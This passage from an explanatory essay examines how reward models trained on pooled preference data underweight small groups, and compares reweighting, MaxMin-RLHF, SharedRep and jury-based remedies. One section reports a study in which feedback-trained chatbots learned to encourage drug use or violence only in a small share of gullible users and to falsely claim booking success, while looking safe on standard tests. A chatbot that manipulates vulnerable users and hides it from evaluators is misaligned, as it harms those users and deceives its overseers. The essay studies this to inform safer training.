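where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 0.05$, a value that Zhang and colleagues used in some of their training, a lead of 0.405 multiplies the odds by about 3,300. Including the group at 0.5% reduces that to about 2,600. Real training may stop well short of this optimum, but a 60% majority can clearly end up with far more than 60% of the answers.

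In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proved that a reward model fitted to pooled data reproduces this weighted average of the groups' preferences. They also derived a minimum error for each group, which grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and is proportional to one minus its share of the data. That factor is 0.8 for a group with 20% of the data and 0.995 for one with 0.5%, so the theorem shows that both groups lose out but gives little indication of how much worse the rarer one fares.

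They then trained reward models on choices that GPT-4 made in the role of two groups with conflicting tastes:

| Ratio of majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the loss in accuracy for the minority had already occurred when one group outnumbered the other by 2:1. At 10:1, the model predicted the minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss would. Yet on a test population with the same 10:1 split, it would appear better than the model trained on equal numbers, with an overall accuracy of 68.9% against 67.1%.

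### Giving the group's comparisons more weight

The most direct remedy is to multiply the group's part of the training objective. If $w_g$ is the weight of group $g$, the reward model is trained to minimize

$$-\sum_g w_g \sum_{i \in g} \log \sigma\left(r_{\text{chosen},i} - r_{\text{rejected},i}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Survey weights would do the opposite, since they scale an oversampled group back to its share of the population.

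A weight of 44 would reverse the order in the example, but it would add no information. Community Alignment would be expected to include 18 or so group members, and each one's mistakes and peculiarities would count 44 times. By Kish's formula the design effect is about 7, so the 3,603 raters would give roughly the precision of 500 equally weighted raters. Recruiting members until they supply 18% of the comparisons has the same effect on the pooled preference without relying so heavily on a few people.

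False claims of membership make the remedy much less effective. If only a third of those who claim membership are real members and the rest judge like the majority, about 42% of claimants prefer A. Claimants would then have to supply 55% of the comparisons to put B ahead.

Some forms of reweighting can work against the group. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) studied a correction meant to reduce differences between groups in ordinary prediction tasks. In groups where an event was more common, the correction lowered its predicted chance by 1.5 percentage points for minorities and 0.4 for majorities. The group in the running case is both small and more often harmed, so a similar correction could lower the predicted chance that a response harms its members. The study didn't involve preference data, but it is a good reason to check what a weight is supposed to equalize.

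*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) replaces a fixed weight with a constraint that the reward model must predict different groups' choices about equally well. This targets the failure in the 10:1 experiment. However, a developer needs enough comparisons from each group to measure the model's accuracy for that group, and a model can meet the constraint while predicting every group's choices poorly.

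### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues proposed a separate reward model for each group and a main model that does as well as possible for whichever group fares worst. In simplified form, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{u}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r_u(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\pi$ is the main model, $r_u$ is group $u$'s reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and the last term is the penalty for changing too far from the starting model. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and trains the main model to raise it. The group's share of the population does not appear in the formula.

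The method can run without group labels. It assigns each rater to the reward model that best explains their choices, retrains each reward model on its assigned raters, and repeats. With two groups of equal size, this sorted every simulated rater correctly after four rounds. A rare group is much harder to find because an algorithm set to produce two clusters will tend to split raters by their largest difference, such as whether they prefer long or short answers.

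In tests on three pairs of simulated groups, single-reward training with a 10:1 ratio of majority to minority produced models that beat the starting model on 45% to 46% of prompts by the minority's standards. MaxMin models won 56% to 60%, with no loss for the majority. But each comparison used only 50 prompts, so the margin of error is about 14 points either way. The MaxMin models also seem to have been trained on equal numbers of raters from each group, so a fairer comparison is with single-reward training at 1:1, where the second group's win rates were 52% to 54%.

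Scores from different groups are also hard to compare. Predicted choices depend only on differences between scores, so raising all of one group's scores equally doesn't change its predictions but can change which group appears worst off. A developer therefore has to choose a common scale, and that choice partly determines which groups the method protects. *MPO* (2025) adds the practical objections that such training is unstable and that multiple reward models are expensive.

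### Borrowing features from the majority

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, tested how well MaxMin works when the worst-off group is also small. They repeated the MaxMin experiment with film reviews and found that the minority needed to supply about 20% of the data before its results came close to the majority's. This is because MaxMin learns each group's reward model from that group's comparisons alone, and protecting the worst-off group does little good if the developer has a poor estimate of what that group wants.

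Their alternative assumes that groups care about many of the same features but in different proportions. It writes the parameters of group $u$'s reward model as

$$\theta_u = B\,w_u.$$

Every rater's comparisons help to estimate $B$, which describes the shared features, and $w_u$ describes how the group combines them. The main model is then trained to maximize the worst-off group's reward as before, with a deduction for uncertainty. As in small-area estimation, data from other groups helps with the estimate for a group with little data. The paper's error bound shrinks with the size of the whole dataset instead of the group's part of it. The group's own data must still matter, though, since without any raters from the group there would be no evidence for estimating $w_u$.

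The researchers simulated two groups for each task. For film reviews, the majority wanted short texts, while the minority wanted mainly positive but also short ones. For school mathematics, both groups valued correct answers, but the majority preferred brevity and the minority preferred elaborate, step-by-step reasoning. The table gives the minority's average score. A MaxMin model trained with the true rewards scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics.

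| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

In the review results, SharedRep did better at every share, and at 1% it also raised the majority's score from 0.445 to 0.693. The mathematics results are harder to interpret because MaxMin scored higher at 1% than at 5%, and SharedRep got slightly worse as the minority supplied more data. One would not expect either pattern if the amount of minority data determined the scores, so chance differences between training runs may explain some of the gaps.

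Both tasks also suited the method because the researchers gave the two groups a shared preference. A concentrated harm may depend on a feature that nobody else reacts to. The majority's comparisons would then contribute little to estimating that feature, and the group would again depend on its own small amount of data.

In a third, preliminary experiment, the minority cared only about helpfulness and the majority mostly about harmlessness. The majority had the lower scores, so training for the worst-off group would favor the majority. This objective protects a rare group only if that group has the lowest average score. A group that is seriously harmed by 1% of answers may be happy with the other 99%, and so may not have the lowest average.

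### Separate models and chosen juries

Several methods from 2026 are designed to keep groups' preferences separate. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues that averaging is unfair as a procedure, because a preference's influence depends on how often it occurs in the data. It proposes optimizing a separate reward for each pattern of preference. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) evaluates each answer against the rewards of its own preference group, so the majority's scores don't set the standard for everyone.

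*PAFO* (2026) starts with a reward model trained on everyone's data, which mostly reflects the majority, and trains a separate copy of it further on each minority's data. Each minority's comparisons can then go toward teaching the copy what is distinctive about that group, but the method requires group labels during training.

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) also builds reward models for minorities. Its method discards pairs on which the minority agrees with a general reward model, then gives less weight to pairs on which the two diverge, to keep the minority's model from becoming too biased. The lower weight may be reasonable for cultural tastes, but it would weaken the evidence of a concentrated harm, because that evidence is strong disagreement with the general model.

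Separate models help users only if each user gets the right one. Members of a hidden population would have to identify themselves, or the system would have to infer their membership. If neither happens, they get the majority's model.

A developer can also choose whose judgments count for each kind of prompt. In jury learning, a model predicts how individual raters would judge an item, and the developer specifies the makeup of the jury whose predicted votes decide the outcome. The outcome also depends on the voting rule. In the running example, a jury of 12 group members would produce a majority against the harmful response only 16% of the time, because 60% of members don't object to it. If three objections were enough to reject the response, that jury would reject it 92% of the time, while a jury of 12 people from outside the group would reject it only 2% of the time.

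### When a model learns to single out a minority

Averaging hides a group's preferences only when the model can't distinguish its members' conversations from other people's. A reward model takes the prompt as input along with the response, so it can learn a different preference for prompts that mention recovery from anorexia. If group members supplied 60% of the comparisons on such prompts, the pooled preference for A in the example would be 27%, and B would win without extra weight on the group's ratings.

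The same ability can work against a small group. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. In one setting, simulated users told a therapist chatbot about urges such as drug use or violence. Most rewarded sound advice, but some rewarded encouragement, and their background information implied that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot.

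The team started with a version of Llama that already had safety training. In each round, the model answered simulated users, the users rated the answers, and the team trained the model on the ratings. When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement of harmful behavior, the model learned to encourage it in those users and to behave properly with nearly everyone else. The effect showed little sign of fading at even smaller shares. It also appeared when the team didn't tell the model outright that these users were gullible.

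With 2% of users susceptible, the problem didn't show up on standard tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity, where the model's scores were no different from before. Mixing in established safety data did little to stop the behavior, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data, though it could make the model look safer on those tests. Using another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better in some settings. In a ticket-booking setting, however, the filter stopped the chatbot from falsely reporting success but led it to talk users out of booking instead.

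These users were simulated, and the researchers chose settings where they expected problems. Williams and colleagues cite a concurrent study with real people in which training on raters' judgments led models to mislead the raters. They also found harmful behavior in a second family of models with up to 27 billion parameters, but these results don't show how often it would arise among real users. The closest real event so far is the flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025, although the flattery wasn't directed at a minority of users. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have contributed to the flattery.

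Paid raters are a somewhat safer source of ratings because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. It can exploit weaknesses that raters share but can't tailor an answer to an individual rater. This protection disappears when raters judge replies to their own prompts, which is also the arrangement that best brings out a rare group's concerns. A developer who uses this arrangement should have someone other than the original rater review a sample of the highly rated answers.

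### Whether a small group should count for more

Giving 0.5% of users 18% of the influence seems to violate equal say. Coyne distinguishes between raters as extensions of the designers, as sources of evidence, and as holders of authority, and describes majority rule as the default for settling disagreements when raters hold authority. One reason to accept majority rule is that people who lose one vote may win others. This offers some reassurance to a group with ordinary tastes, but on the few questions where a response harms mainly its own members, a rare group can expect to lose whenever the majority disagrees with it.

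The case for extra weight is clearest when the stakes differ. A click records which response someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. Suppose the choice between A and B matters by one unit to each person outside the group and by $L$ units to each member. Switching from A to B then costs the majority a net 0.2 units per person, since 60% lose and 40% gain, and benefits the group by $0.9L$ per member. At 0.5% of users, B is better overall if

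$$0.005 \times 0.9L > 0.995 \times 0.2, \qquad \text{or} \qquad L > 44.$$

This is the same number as the weight in the earlier table. A weight of 44 treats everyone's interests equally if a member of the group has 44 times as much at stake as someone in the majority. That seems plausible when members risk a relapse and the majority would lose a few dieting tips, but it would be absurd if members merely disliked the chatbot's tone.

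Maximizing the worst-off group's reward goes further, because it sets no limit on what the majority may have to give up. It also treats a group that wants protection the same as one that wants, say, more abuse of its rivals. Zhang and colleagues stress that they want models to be able to learn diverse preferences, and do not recommend steering models toward every preference people hold.

Any such scheme depends on a choice of groups, which can matter more than the formula. Ten yes-or-no traits define 1,024 groups, most of them tiny. If a developer protects them all, the lowest score will often come from a group with few raters and an unlucky sample. Protecting only the groups on standard demographic forms leaves out people recovering from anorexia. An algorithm can find groups without an explicit list, but it favors those large enough to show up in the data. Organized groups may also lobby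 for inclusion, which is hard for people in hiding to do.

Coyne recommends splitting rating tasks into separate dimensions and choosing the raters' role for each one. A developer could let all users decide about tone and length, but treat group members as the best source of evidence on whether a response harms them. For harm, an upper limit may be easier to defend than a weight. The developer would maximize the average reward while ensuring that no kind of response harms more than, say, 10% of any listed group. In the running case, if 40% of a random sample of 96 members objected, that would be clear evidence of a breach, whatever the group's share of users.

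Someone still has to set the limit, decide what counts as harm and choose the groups, and companies now do this themselves. Coyne notes that an organization can give some of its authority to an independent body, as governments do with some agencies. Such a body could hear from groups the developer hadn't thought to list, but its decisions would bind the company only if the company or a law gave it that power.
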